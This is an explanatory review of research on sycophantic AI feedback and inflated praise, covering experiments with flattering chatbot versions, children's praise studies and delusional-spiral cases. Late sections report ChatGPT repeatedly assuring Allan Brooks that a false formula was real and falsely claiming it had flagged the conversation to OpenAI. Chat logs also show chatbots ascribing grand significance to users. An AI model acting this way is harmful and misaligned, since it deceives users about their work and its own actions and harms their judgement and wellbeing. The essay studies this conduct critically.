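People may also overrate what they achieve with AI when it doesn't flatter them. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) had 246 people in the United States answer 20 logical reasoning questions from the Law School Admission Test. Participants had to consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o) at least once on every question. They could copy each question with a button and paste it into the chat, so ChatGPT often had little of their own thinking to praise.

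On average, the participants got 13.0 questions right but thought they had got 16.5 right. In an earlier study, 3,543 people who answered the same questions without AI averaged 9.5. ChatGPT probably helped, but people thought it had helped more than it did.

Flattery during the session can explain very little of this error. Before they started, the participants predicted they would get 16.0 right with ChatGPT's help, and only about half a point of the 3.5-point overestimate appeared after that. They also overrated ChatGPT. After the test they thought it would have got 17.7 right on its own, but it averaged 13.7 when the researchers ran it alone 100 times. Someone who thinks a tool is nearly always right will naturally think the same of the answers she got with it.

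The participants were not good at telling which of their answers were wrong. Their confidence averaged 82 out of 100 on right answers and 77 on wrong ones. When one right and one wrong answer from the same person were compared, the person was more confident about the right one 62% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance. For 36 of the 246 people, this figure was 50% or lower. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* warns that stopping after one prompt limits ChatGPT's usefulness more than people realise. Stopping then also gives them little chance to see the model contradict itself. Boyes (2025) lists a possible remedy, a short "explain-back" task before people submit an answer, which might show them that they have not understood it.

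People who reported more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores slightly more. In the debugging experiment, by contrast, the highly sycophantic chatbot distorted the beliefs of frequent chatbot users less than those of other students. Familiarity may help people notice when a chatbot is just agreeing with them but also make them trust its answers too much.

Fernandes and colleagues found the same pattern in a second study of 452 people, this time recruiting their own group without AI and paying people for judging their performance accurately. Overconfidence after using an assistant is therefore not evidence of flattery on its own. The experiments on agreeable chatbots largely avoid this problem because they compare people who all used AI. The exception is the 5.4-point rise with the baseline assistant in the number task, which is a change over time without a comparison group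 that worked without a chatbot.

However, using AI did not raise people's opinion of their own unaided ability. Participants in the first study were too optimistic about the answers they had produced with ChatGPT, but after working with it for about 40 minutes, they thought they would get 11.61 logic questions right without it, compared with 11.64 before the test.

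## An experiment with AI feedback on people's own emails

Naveed and Fain's automated test showed how far an assistant's feedback leans towards work that its user claims to like. They also had people write their own emails and then ask an assistant about them. This is much closer to asking for feedback on a draft grant application than guessing a number rule or discussing gun control is. The researchers measured whether the emails improved, but not what the writers thought of them.

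### Two emails and four versions of an assistant

The 198 participants lived in the United States, and 64% of them described their written English as advanced. Each wrote two emails of a kind that appears in TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language. In one, a customer tells an online shop that it has sent cheaper headphones than the ones he ordered. In the other, a tenant asks a property manager to deal with late-night noise from the neighbours upstairs. The instructions listed three things each email had to do, such as asking for a date by which the shop would reply and solve the problem.

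People typed a first draft without help, in a text box that blocked pasting. They then had to ask the assistant for feedback at least twice before submitting a final version. The assistant could comment on a draft but had instructions not to rewrite it.

Naveed and Fain randomly assigned each person to one of the four versions of GPT-5.4-mini from their automated test: objective, baseline, mildly sycophantic (the soft prompt) or strongly sycophantic (the hard prompt). These versions behave very differently in some situations. When a simulated user kept pressing for a different answer to a factual question, the objective version's final answer was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the baseline and 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic version.

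Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, graded the first and final drafts on the TOEFL scale from 0 to 5, in half-point steps. It graded each draft separately and was not told which version of the assistant the writer had used or whether the draft was a first or a final one.

| Version of the assistant | Average gain | Final score compared with baseline (95% confidence interval) | Average words added |
|---|---|---|---|
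| Objective | +0.337 | +0.027 (−0.126 to +0.179) | 14.65 |
| Baseline | +0.285 | – | 8.88 |
| Mildly sycophantic | +0.316 | +0.042 (−0.120 to +0.203) | 6.69 |
| Strongly sycophantic | +0.239 | +0.036 (−0.114 to +0.186) | 8.78 |

The average gain across all four versions was 0.296 points, about what it would be if six emails in ten had gone up by half a point and the rest had stayed the same. Nobody revised an email without feedback, so the study can't show how much of the improvement came from the assistant and how much from reading the draft again.

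The comparison of final scores adjusts for the quality of each person's first draft. In the table, people with the strongly sycophantic version gained the least but still finished slightly ahead of the baseline group, so they must have started with somewhat better drafts, which leave less room for improvement. After the adjustment, the four versions' final scores were almost identical, and the small differences could easily be due to chance.

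### What the confidence intervals rule out

A 95% confidence interval is, roughly, the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. For the objective version, the interval runs from 0.126 points worse than the baseline to 0.179 points better. The study is therefore good evidence against a large effect. If candid feedback had typically improved these emails by half a point more than ordinary feedback did, the interval would almost certainly have extended above 0.179.

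But the intervals are wide compared with the whole improvement from first draft to final draft, which was only about 0.3 points. The baseline group gained 0.285 points. At the top of the interval, the objective version would have produced a gain of about 0.46, or 63% more, and at the bottom about 0.16, or 44% less. Similarly, the strongly sycophantic version could have reduced the baseline gain by 40% without the study detecting it. So the study doesn't show that flattering and candid feedback are equally useful to someone revising an email.

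The intervals also compare each version with a baseline that was already sycophantic. Naveed and Fain give no interval for the more natural comparison, between the objective and strongly sycophantic versions. The adjusted scores of these two differ by only 0.009 points, in favour of the sycophantic one, but with about 50 people in each group, this difference is probably about as uncertain as the others.

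An average can also hide opposite effects. Candid criticism might help someone whose first draft scored 2 and do nothing for someone whose draft scored 4.5. The paper does not report separate results for weak and strong drafts, or the average score of the first drafts. Since most participants considered themselves advanced writers, many may have had little left to improve.

### More words, but not clearly better emails

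People who used the objective version added about eight more words than people who used the mildly sycophantic one, with an interval from about 3 to 14. This was the only clear difference in how people revised. People had about three exchanges with the assistant per email, whichever version they used. The researchers also found no reliable difference in how much of the text people changed, counting additions, deletions and substitutions.

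If praise makes people think a draft is finished, those who get more of it should revise less. Users of the mildly sycophantic version did add the fewest words, but users of the strongly sycophantic version added as many as the baseline group, which doesn't fit this explanation. A simpler explanation is that the objective version asked for more details and people supplied them. Someone can add a sentence about the original packaging because the assistant suggested it and still think the email was fine before.

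The additional words did not detectably improve quality. They may have been wasted effort, or they may have helped in ways the grades did not measure. The TOEFL scale rewards correct and varied language, enough detail and a suitable tone, whereas a customer mainly wants to know whether the email will get him the right headphones.

### Why the versions may have made so little difference

Naveed and Fain suggest that they may have missed differences in quality because the tasks were easy. A complaint about headphones has a standard form, and most adults have written something like it. A flattering assistant can do more harm to a business plan or a short story, where a serious fault may be hard for the writer to see and hard to fix.

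Every version of the assistant, including the strongly sycophantic one, received the list of requirements and the same additional instructions to help the participant improve the email, identify problems with clarity, grammar or tone, and check whether the draft met each requirement. An assistant that called a draft wonderful could therefore still mention that it didn't say when the package had arrived, and the writer could fix this whether or not she believed the compliment. But the instruction to identify problems conflicts with the instruction never to correct the user directly, and the paper does not analyse the comments that people received, so it is unclear which had more influence.

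It is also unclear whether the versions differed much in how they praised people's work. In the automated test of feedback, the strongly sycophantic version favoured users' own work about as much as the baseline did. If the same was true of the emails, three of the four groups got much the same treatment, and only the objective version's group was treated very differently.

The AI grader is another reason for caution. If GPT-5.6 Sol bunched its grades in the middle, as the models in the marking studies did, any real differences between the groups would look smaller than they were. It may also share some preferences with GPT-5.4-mini, since OpenAI made both. People who followed the assistant's advice would then tend to get higher grades than a human reader would give them, which would exaggerate the overall gain. Naveed and Fain recommend that future studies add human graders.

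The experiment also required participants to ask for feedback twice, though they were free to ignore the second opinion. Outside the experiment, someone who hears that her email is excellent may send it immediately, which is one of the most likely ways for undeserved praise to do damage. The study is therefore better evidence about the quality of the suggestions than about how praise affects the decision to stop working.

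### What the writers thought of their emails

The writing study's only questionnaire came before the first draft and covered people's English, their experience of TOEFL and how often they used AI writing assistants. People were not asked to rate an email before or after the feedback, so the study did not test how the assistant affected self-assessment.

People whose final emails get the same score can still have very different opinions of their work. Suppose two people each finish with an email worth 3.5. One used the objective version and thinks her email is worth 3.5, while the other used the strongly sycophantic version and thinks his is worth 5. Her bias is zero and his is 1.5 points. He may be more surprised when the shop misunderstands him, and he may take less care over the next email.

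The researchers could have measured this by asking people to rate each email from 0 to 5 after the first draft and again after the last. Subtracting the grades from these ratings would have given each group's bias and shown whether it grew more with the flattering versions. Because everyone wrote two emails, the ratings would also have shown how often people rated their better email higher, which is a rough test of discrimination.

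### The companion study of opinions

Naveed and Fain did ask people about their confidence, and about the assistant, in a separate study, where 200 other people discussed three proposals with one of the four versions of the assistant. The proposals were stronger content moderation on social media, a standard four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. Before and after the conversation, participants rated their agreement with each proposal and their confidence in that opinion on five-point scales.

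People liked the objective version less, even though it had instructions to be respectful and not combative. They gave it an average of 3.66 out of 5 for treating their viewpoint respectfully, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version. Satisfaction averaged 3.76 with the objective version and 4.41 with the baseline, while trust averaged 3.73 and 4.26. The objective version also had instructions to be brief and skip unnecessary praise, so it's unclear from the study whether people minded the disagreement or the lack of warmth.

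Making the assistant more sycophantic than the baseline did not make people like it significantly more. A developer that wants satisfied users may therefore gain little by adding flattery to a model like this one, but could lose approval by removing it.

Confidence rose by an average of 0.38 points after the conversations, and this average did not differ reliably between versions. However, confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version, compared with 3.6% of those with the baseline. After adjustment for topic and people's initial views, the odds of a fall were about five times as high with the objective version, though the interval runs from about 2 to nearly 14. When the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested, the evidence for any difference among the four versions was borderline. Confidence also fell in 9.7% of discussions with the strongly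 sycophantic version, more than with the baseline, so the results don't simply show that flattery protects confidence.

People who become less confident don't necessarily become more accurate. There is no way to check whether a four-day week should become standard, so the study can't show who had been too sure. About 37% of discussions changed people's ratings of a proposal, with no significant difference between versions.

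These results do not show how the email writers felt about their assistants, because the writing study did not include the same questions. People may well accept criticism of an email more easily than disagreement about politics, because they have asked for the criticism and can use it at once. But they may also resent it more, since the email is their own work.

### A challenging chatbot and a relationship problem

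Another experiment found that people may dislike a chatbot that disagrees with them and still think it has done them good. The Korean article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) describes the study, which Hall and Hart published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in October 2026. Hall and Hart had 438 people choose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discuss it with a chatbot that validated their thinking, one that challenged it, or a popular model with its default behaviour.

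People who talked to the validating chatbot liked it more, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more. They also wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in more depth, which Hall and Hart take as a sign of greater mental effort. The default chatbot affected enjoyment and effort in much the same way as the validating one.

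Participants liked the challenging chatbot less, which matches the result of the opinion study. Naveed and Fain also asked whether the conversation had helped people think more deeply about the topic. The answers would have been a useful comparison, but they report only the ratings of respect, satisfaction and trust. As with the longer replies here, the objective version led the email writers to write more, but the extra words did not make their emails detectably better.

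As Lee points out, Hall and Hart measured whether people felt they had learned, not whether they made better decisions. That feeling is itself a self-assessment, and it can be wrong. The pupils learning English, for example, valued their AI comments highly, but their next essays were hardly better.

People's preference for an agreeable chatbot does not prove that they believe it either. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that most people, given a choice of response styles, preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel most understood, not because of the quality of its advice. Someone could choose an assistant for its warmth and still ask a colleague whether an email is any good.

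## Inflated praise from parents and teachers

Psychologists studied excessive praise long before chatbots could give it. In their experiments someone, usually a child, heard praise and then chose a new task, coped with a failure or sat an exam. These experiments therefore provide more evidence than the chatbot experiments about how people behave after praise, but much less about whether praise makes them misjudge their work.

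### One extra word about a drawing

In the main experiment on inflated praise, reported in *That's not Just Beautiful—That's Incredibly Beautiful!* (Brummelman, Thomaes and colleagues, 2014), 240 children aged 8 to 12 copied Van Gogh's *Wild Roses* at NEMO, a science museum in the Netherlands. An experimenter pretended to take each drawing to a professional painter in another room and came back with a handwritten note. Some notes said "You made an incredibly beautiful drawing!", some said "You made a beautiful drawing!" and the rest had no comment on the drawing. The children then chose what to draw next, picking four times between a complex figure and a simple one. The experimenter told them that they might make many mistakes with the complex figures but would learn a lot.

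On average, the note made no difference to how many hard figures the children chose. But its effect depended on their self-esteem, which the researchers had measured by asking how happy they were with themselves. After the inflated note, children chose about a quarter of a figure fewer for each standard deviation lower they scored on self-esteem. After the plain compliment, they chose about 0.3 of a figure more. Without praise, self-esteem made no clear difference.

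Compared with plain praise, inflated praise reliably reduced the number of hard figures only among children more than 1.3 standard deviations below the average in self-esteem. It increased the number among those more than half a standard deviation above. If self-esteem follows a bell curve, these groups are about 10% and 31% of children, so inflated praise discouraged a small minority and encouraged about three times as many. The evidence is fairly weak, since the results for both notes only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance.

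Brummelman and colleagues think praise sets a standard. A child who hears she drew incredibly well may feel she has to do so again. If she doubts herself, choosing an easy figure is safer. They did not measure this worry, but they tested two other explanations. The children found the inflated note as sincere as the plain one and did not take it to mean that the painter thought they had little talent.

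The researchers asked the children what the painter thought of their ability, but not how good they thought their own drawings were, so the experiment doesn't show whether the extra word made anyone overrate a drawing. A child could have avoided the hard figures because she thought her drawing was marvellous and wanted to protect her reputation, or because she thought it was ordinary and expected the painter to find out.

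The same paper examined which children get inflated praise. The researchers described six imaginary children to 712 adults, mostly mothers, and asked what they would say to each about a drawing, a maths problem or a piano performance. The adults' praise was inflated 33% of the time for children with low self-esteem and 18% of the time for children with high self-esteem. In a second study, 114 parents gave their own children 12 maths problems at home. They praised the children about six times in five minutes, and a quarter of the praise was inflated. Children with lower self-esteem got more inflated praise, even after accounting for how many problems they had solved.

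The researchers in these studies counted praise as inflated if it contained a word such as "incredibly" or "perfect", however good the work was. The children in the second study solved 11 of the 12 problems on average, so "Very good!" was often true. Vennemeyer and colleagues' measure of excess praise from AI models avoids this problem by subtracting the praise that the work deserves.

AI assistants may not share the adults' habit of giving extra praise to people who doubt themselves. In earlier tests, the assistants judged a text more harshly when users said they disliked it. Disliking one draft is different from having low self-esteem, but an anxious writer who criticises her own story may get inflated praise from her mother and an unfairly negative review from a chatbot.

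### Praise over time and what children read into it

A study of one note from a stranger can't show how years of inflated praise affect a child. Brummelman also led a follow-up, *When Parents' Praise Inflates, Children's Self-Esteem Deflates* (2017), which observed 120 Dutch parents with their children, aged 7 to 11, and then followed the children over time. It compared the theory that inflated praise lowers children's self-esteem by setting standards they cannot meet with the theory that children come to believe the praise and develop narcissistic views of themselves.

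Parents' inflated praise predicted lower self-esteem. The second theory also had some support. *The Apple of Daddy's Eye*, a paper on narcissism in fathers and their children, mentions a link between inflated praise and narcissistic traits in children of this age who have high self-esteem. These studies observed families without changing how parents behaved, so something else about the parents could explain the results. But the results still suggest that inflated praise may lower some people's opinion of themselves while raising others'.

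Lavish praise can also reveal low expectations. In *You did incredibly well!*, 63 pupils aged 10 to 13 read stories in which two students each got 7 out of 10 questions right and their teacher praised them differently. Most of the pupils thought the student who got inflated praise was less smart. This makes sense, because a teacher who is amazed by a 7 probably expected less. A novice programmer whose AI assistant lavishly praises a ten-line script could draw the same conclusion.

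But children may not reason this way about themselves. *Does teacher praise make children feel less smart?* (2026) reports two experiments in a virtual classroom, with 212 and 225 children. Each child performed a task as well as a virtual classmate did, and the teacher praised the child, the classmate, both or neither. The praise did not make children feel less smart. The second experiment suggests that they took it as a sign that the teacher liked them. Someone who takes praise this way may enjoy it without changing her opinion of her work.

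### Telling children that they are smart

Research on praise for intelligence is more famous and more disputed. In *Praise for Intelligence Can Undermine Children's Motivation and Performance* (Mueller and Dweck, 1998), American fifth graders solved pattern-completion puzzles. An experimenter told every child that they had done very well. Some children also heard "You must be smart at these problems", others heard "You must have worked hard at these problems", and a control group heard neither. The children then tried a much harder set and were told that they had done "a lot worse". Finally, they got a third set as easy as the first.

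The table gives the main results of the first of six studies, which involved 128 children.

| Measure | Praised for intelligence | Praised for effort | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred problems they could do well on to problems they would learn from | 67% | 8% | About half |
| Wanted to take the problems home (1–6) | 3.25 | 4.53 | 4.30 |
| Enjoyed the problems (1–6) | 4.11 | 4.89 | 4.52 |
| Change in problems solved, first set to third | −0.92 | +1.21 | +0.13 |

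In the third study, the children described the problems to a child in another state whom they would never meet, and reported their own scores. Of those praised for intelligence, 38% exaggerated their scores, compared with 13% of those praised for effort. Mueller and Dweck argue that praise for intelligence teaches children to treat a result as a measure of how smart they are. They then see a later failure as evidence that they are not smart, which makes it more painful and more tempting to hide.

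Mueller and Dweck asked the children how well they thought they had done. In each of the first four studies, the answers did not differ reliably between the groups, so praise for intelligence didn't clearly raise children's ratings of their performance more than praise for effort did. However, some of the studies had only 17 children per group and could have missed a moderate difference.

Mueller and Dweck's studies cannot show what effect the exaggeration had, including whether it made the children overconfident, because no group heard its true scores. The experimenter told all the children that they had solved at least 80% of the problems they had answered. In the first study, they had solved about two thirds on average.

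Later experiments have had mixed results. Bennett-Pierre, Chernuta and colleagues, in *Effects of Praise and “Easy” Feedback on Children’s Persistence and Self-Evaluations*, list several in which young children, mostly aged 5 or 6, persisted more or took on harder tasks after praise for effort than after praise for ability. Two more recent projects with older children, including their own, did not find this. Li and Bates tested 624 Chinese children in three studies, published as *You can't change your basic ability, but you work at things* (2019). In the first, which followed the original closely, children praised for effort did slightly better after the failure. The difference was barely statistically significant, and the type of praise affected none of the eight measures of motivation and explanations for failure. The other two studies found no benefit from praising effort. In an earlier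 version of the paper, *Does mindset affect children’s ability, school achievement, or response to challenge?*, Li and Bates calculate that the original difference in performance was about 1.3 standard deviations, which is enormous for one sentence of praise. Each of their studies had about an 85% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3.

Bennett-Pierre and colleagues also found no difference in the United States, so the lack of a difference may not be specific to China. They gave 150 children aged 7 and 8 two easy puzzles and then one that was too hard to finish in the time allowed. Children who heard "You must be good at puzzles" persisted about as much, and felt about as good about their puzzle skills, as children who heard "You must have worked hard on that puzzle". With 30 children in each group, the study could reliably detect only a large difference, but its result is still some evidence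 against the very large effects in the original study.

It is therefore uncertain how much harm praise for intelligence does, and the harm may depend on the children and the setting. In any case, the tests of four models found that AI assistants mostly praise the user's work, so the note about the drawing is a closer parallel to their feedback than "You must be smart".

### Cheerful emails to failing students

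*Attempting to Improve the Academic Performance of Struggling College Students* (Forsyth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2007) reports that encouragement failed to help the weakest students in a large psychology course, contrary to the researchers' expectations. They recruited 90 students who had got a C, D or F on the first exam, and emailed each of them a review question every week for six weeks. A third of the students got only the question. Another third also got a message urging them to take responsibility for their grades. The rest also got a message about keeping up their self-esteem, such as "Hold your head—and your self-esteem—high".

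Among the students who started with a D or F, the marks of those who got the self-esteem messages fell from 57% on the first exam to 38% on the final. The marks of the D and F students in the other two groups did not change. The C students' marks fell somewhat, but the drop did not depend on which message they got.

Forsyth and colleagues suggest that the emails made weak students feel good about themselves whatever their results, so they studied less. This is plausible, but the study did not measure how much anyone studied. The emails may not even have raised self-esteem. At the end of the course, students who received the self-esteem emails gave slightly more positive answers about themselves, but the difference among the three groups was not statistically significant, and 17 students did not answer.

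The 19-point fall is large, but only about 15 of the students with a D or F got the self-esteem messages, and the result was the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Surprising results from small groups often fail to replicate. Forsyth and colleagues thought it would be unethical to repeat the experiment unchanged because they now had reason to think it might harm students, and they urged other researchers to publish any relevant data they already had.

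The emails were also closer to emotional validation than to praise of students' work, because they told students to feel good about themselves after a bad result. The parallel with AI is a student who tells a chatbot she failed an exam and gets a page of comfort but no advice about what to study.

The study also helps explain why so many schools have tried to raise self-esteem. Students with higher self-esteem at the end of the course had done better on the final exam (a correlation of .26). But when the researchers took account of the first exam, the correlation fell to .09, which was not significant, because the students with higher self-esteem had mostly been doing well already.

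### The case for generous feedback

The psychologists Shelley Taylor and Jonathon Brown argued in *Illusion and Well-Being* (1988) that people are better off with too high an opinion of themselves. They argued that mentally healthy people typically see themselves too positively, exaggerate their control over events and are unrealistically optimistic. In their view, these illusions help people be happy, care about others and do productive, creative work. Forsyth and colleagues quote Taylor and Brown's claim that this makes each person's world "a warmer and more active and beneficial place in which to live".

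When applied to feedback, the argument is strongest for beginners. Early work is usually bad, and people improve only if they carry on. Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 people each write a first story worth 3 out of 10, and that anyone who keeps writing for a year will reach 6. If 40 carry on after hearing the truth and 70 carry on after hearing that their story is a 6, flattery produces 30 more decent writers. All 70 overrated their first story, but it would be odd to call the result a failure.

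Some research on praise supports parts of this argument. Mueller and Dweck cite a 1975 study in which children told they had "excellent ability" in mathematics improved more than children told they had worked hard. In Mueller and Dweck's own second and fourth studies, which included no failure, praise for intelligence did not reduce enjoyment or persistence. At the museum, inflated praise made children with high self-esteem more willing to take on difficult figures than plain praise did.

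But the example assumes that flattered writers learn as much in a year as the others. If someone who thinks her story is a 6 sees no reason to work on the dialogue, she may reach only a 4. It also assumes that people need a false verdict to carry on, when they may only need encouragement. A teacher could tell a beginner that her story is weak, that first stories usually are, and that one scene shows she can write.

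Some evidence suggests that praise can encourage people without exaggerating. The plain compliment on a drawing was enough to make children with low self-esteem choose more hard figures. *Parental praise and children’s exploration*, an experiment in virtual reality, found that such children explored more after modest praise from their parents than after none, while inflated praise had no such benefit. But modest praise made children with high self-esteem explore less. In an experiment described in *Not all praise is equal*, from Teachers College, Columbia University, children practised difficult physical tasks longer after praise for their effort and strategies than after no feedback. Bennett-Pierre and colleagues found a similar advantage for praising effort over saying nothing, though they had not planned that comparison. *The Apple of Daddy’s Eye* reports that parents' warmth predicted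 children's self-esteem, but their tendency to see their child as more special than others did not.

### A high opinion and an inflated one

Many studies since 1988 have tested whether people who overrate themselves are happier. In *Self-Enhancement and Psychological Adjustment* (2019), Michael Dufner and colleagues combined results from 299 groups, nearly 127,000 people in all. People with unrealistically positive views of themselves tended to be more satisfied with life and less depressed, and studies that followed people over time suggested that the positive views came first. People who overrated themselves also made a good impression on strangers, but they had no such advantage with people who had known them longer.

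However, it is difficult to tell whether such people benefit from overrating themselves or just from rating themselves highly. If Ann and Ben both score 4 out of 10 on a vocabulary test, but Ann rates her vocabulary at 7 and Ben rates his at 4, Ann's opinion of herself is both higher and more inflated. Either could explain why she is happier than Ben. It is more useful to compare Ann with Carla, who rates herself at 7 and scores 7. Ann should be happier than Carla if inflation itself helps, and equally happy if only a high opinion does.

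The same comparison works for a whole sample, with the equation

well-being = a + b × (self-rating) + c × (tested ability).

If only a high opinion of oneself matters, b is positive and c is zero. If overrating oneself is what helps, b is still positive but c is negative, because among people with the same self-rating, those with less ability overrate themselves more.

Sarah Humberg and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this method in *Is Accurate, Positive, or Inflated Self-Perception Most Advantageous for Psychological Adjustment?* (2019). They examined data from five studies in which people rated their own reasoning or vocabulary and also took tests. How highly people rated themselves best explained most measures of adjustment, though inflation mattered in a few cases. The results generally counted against the ideas that accurate self-knowledge makes people better adjusted and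 that a slight overestimate is ideal.

These findings weaken Taylor and Brown's case less than they might seem to. If a high opinion of oneself improves well-being whether or not it is accurate, then false praise should help as much as deserved praise, as long as the person believes it. The findings do suggest that Carla's position is as good as Ann's. Carla can have the benefits of a high opinion of herself without being wrong, though an opinion based on real skill takes longer to acquire than one based on a compliment.

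Well-being is also not the only thing that matters, and these measures don't show whether a grant application succeeds or whether someone revises a weak chapter. Even if a comforting false belief is not bad in itself, it can lead an applicant to submit a weak draft. Praise that helps a beginner keep writing could harm her if she is about to quit her job to write full time.

### From a child's drawing to an adult's draft

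Most participants in the praise experiments were children, and adults may react less. Brummelman and colleagues expect inflated praise to lose some of its influence over adulthood, as people's sensitivity to others' evaluations tends to decline. But self-esteem can still matter. In *Positive self-statements*, students with low self-esteem felt worse after repeating "I'm a lovable person", while those with high self-esteem felt slightly better.

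The praise also came from people whose opinion mattered, such as a parent, a teacher or a professional painter. A child who has impressed a painter could lose the painter's good opinion by drawing badly next time. An adult may care much less about disappointing ChatGPT, so if insecure children avoid hard tasks because they fear disappointing someone, AI praise should have less of this effect. It might even make difficult things easier to try, because nobody else has to see the attempt. But the painter wrote only one note, while an assistant may comment on every draft a person writes for years. Brummelman and colleagues suggest that repeated praise could have larger and more lasting effects.

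Children in these experiments usually chose a new task or faced a failure soon after the praise. A writer might get AI feedback in March that her novel is brilliant, then get her first rejection in September. If the praise has set a standard in her mind, the rejection may hurt more. She may also decide that the publisher is wrong, because the AI has praised every chapter. No experiment on children's praise covers such a long delay or a disagreement between two judges of the same work.

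The drawing experiment suggests a better way to study AI feedback. Inflated praise had opposite effects on children with low and high self-esteem, which could not be seen in the average number of hard figures they chose. Naveed and Fain found almost no average difference between candid and flattering assistants in the quality of people's emails, but they did not measure the writers' self-esteem. A similar experiment could measure it before the first draft, then ask people to rate their work after the feedback and to choose between an easy and a difficult second task. Researchers could then tell whether inflated praise makes confident writers overrate their work and insecure writers avoid harder work, or whether these effects occur only in children praised by people they want to impress.

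## People who staked money or careers on a chatbot's praise

In most experiments so far, people who believed undeserved praise had little to lose. A child might pick an easier figure to draw, or a customer might send a slightly worse complaint about headphones. Researchers can't ethically ask volunteers to risk their savings or careers on a chatbot's opinion, so most of the evidence about higher stakes comes from news reports, lawsuits and chat logs. The main exception is a trial in Kenya, where small business owners risked their own income when they chose which of an AI adviser's suggestions to follow.

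### Allan Brooks and his formula

For three weeks in May 2025, Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter who lived outside Toronto, believed he had discovered a new mathematical formula. He thought it could take down the internet and power inventions such as a levitation beam, according to DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, which carries the New York Times investigation of his case.

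Futurism reports that Brooks had previously used ChatGPT for financial advice and recipes. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) begins the story on 6 May, when Brooks's eight-year-old son asked him to watch a video about pi and Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain more about it. Over 21 days he spent about 300 hours in conversation with ChatGPT, an average of more than 14 hours a day. OpenAI had withdrawn its flattering update about a week before the conversation began, so the update was not responsible.

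Nolan (2025) reports in *“AI妄想症”正在蔓延*, an article in Fortune's Chinese edition, that ChatGPT kept endorsing Brooks's ideas and led him to believe that the technology the world runs on was in imminent danger. Brooks had doubts, but they did not protect him. The New York Times reported that he asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and that ChatGPT reassured him each time that everything was real.

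When someone asks for reassurance this often, even a little misplaced trust can have a large effect. Suppose, with invented figures, that Brooks started out thinking there was one chance in a thousand that the formula was real, and that he treated each reassurance as very weak evidence, multiplying the odds by only 1.125, as if the assistant praised bad drafts nearly as often as good ones. After 50 reassurances the odds would be 1.125⁵⁰, or about 361, times as high, and he would put the chance at about 27%. That calculation is correct only if the answers were independent. They all came from the same chatbot during one very long exchange, so the fiftieth added almost no evidence to the first.

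Brooks finally escaped the delusion with the help of another chatbot, Google's Gemini. In the marking studies, asking a second model was a poor check because the models tended to make the same mistakes. But if models usually err together, a disagreement between them is worth taking seriously. Gemini also had not been part of the three weeks of conversation in which the first chatbot encouraged him.

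When Brooks confronted ChatGPT, it replied that none of it was real, according to Michigan Public (2026). This was true, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT had become more honest, because Brooks no longer believed in the formula by then and a chatbot that sides with its user would have given the same answer. Nolan reports that Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, later analysed the transcripts and found that ChatGPT had repeatedly and falsely told Brooks that it had flagged their conversation to OpenAI.

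Brooks told Michigan Public that the experience was the most traumatic of his life. He had suicidal thoughts, felt ashamed and embarrassed, and is now in therapy. According to Milton, he is also suing OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT caused his delusion and destroyed his reputation. A court has yet to decide whether OpenAI is liable. Brooks had also liquidated his recruiting business, but Futurism reports that he did so during a divorce, so the liquidation should not be attributed to his belief in ChatGPT.

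### Praise, illness and circumstances

It is hard to say how much of this was due to praise. Brooks had no history of mental illness, but he may have had an undiagnosed one, which he himself worried about afterwards. Talking to a chatbot for 14 hours a day also leaves little time for sleep or other people, and a lack of either could weaken anyone's judgement. The long hours could have been a result of the delusion as well as a cause of it.

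Even ChatGPT's own contribution mixed agreement, praise and false claims. Telling someone that his formula works is agreement, and telling him that he is remarkable for finding it is praise. Either could make him think too highly of his work. The false claims, about the world and about what ChatGPT had done, could have persuaded him without any compliments.

Still, he seriously misjudged his own work, which is more than the chatbot experiments have shown. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that models rarely overpraise work in subjects with definite answers, such as chemistry and economics, so a misjudgement about mathematics is also surprising. But they tested replies to questions with known answers, where a model can easily detect a user's mistake. A new theory can't be checked against a known answer, and their test messages did not follow weeks of mutual encouragement.

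Michigan Public also interviewed a man named James, who was convinced that he had to rescue his chatbot. He read about Brooks in the New York Times and thought, "Oh my God, this is what happened to me". His delusion was about the chatbot rather than anything he had made, so it is not an example of someone overrating their work. But like Brooks, he began to recover because of something outside the conversation.

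The Guardian reported in 2026 that Dennis Biesma had put savings into a business built around a chatbot. An investment is better evidence of belief than a rating on a questionnaire, because people can tell a researcher that an idea is wonderful without risking anything. But people put savings into bad ideas long before chatbots existed. Blaming praise for an investment would require knowing what the person thought of the idea before asking the chatbot, and whether a candid answer would have stopped them.

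Someone who quit her job because a chatbot praised her novel would better represent the people who ask for feedback every day, but well-documented cases of this kind are hard to find. Simon, who said he had resigned to match jars with lids, can't serve as one because he was an unidentified Reddit user who called his own plan awful.

### Nineteen people who reported harm

Chat logs show in more detail than news reports what chatbots say to people like Brooks. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 391,562 messages from the logs of 19 people, an average of more than 20,000 per person. Most of the conversations in which the model could be identified were with GPT-4o. The researchers defined 28 kinds of message, such as a user expressing loneliness or a chatbot claiming to be conscious, and used Gemini 3 Flash to label each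 message with the kinds that applied.

In 37.5% of their messages, the chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user or the topic. One told a user that an idea was "exactly the kind of thing that becomes multibillion-dollar IP". In 3.6% of their messages, the chatbots claimed that other people admired the user. The chatbots often rephrased something the user had said, added to it, and then told the user that it was unique and had enormous implications. When one user suggested that an AI's inability to feel stillness might prevent it from being sentient, the chatbot called this a huge potential angle for AI research and philosophy.

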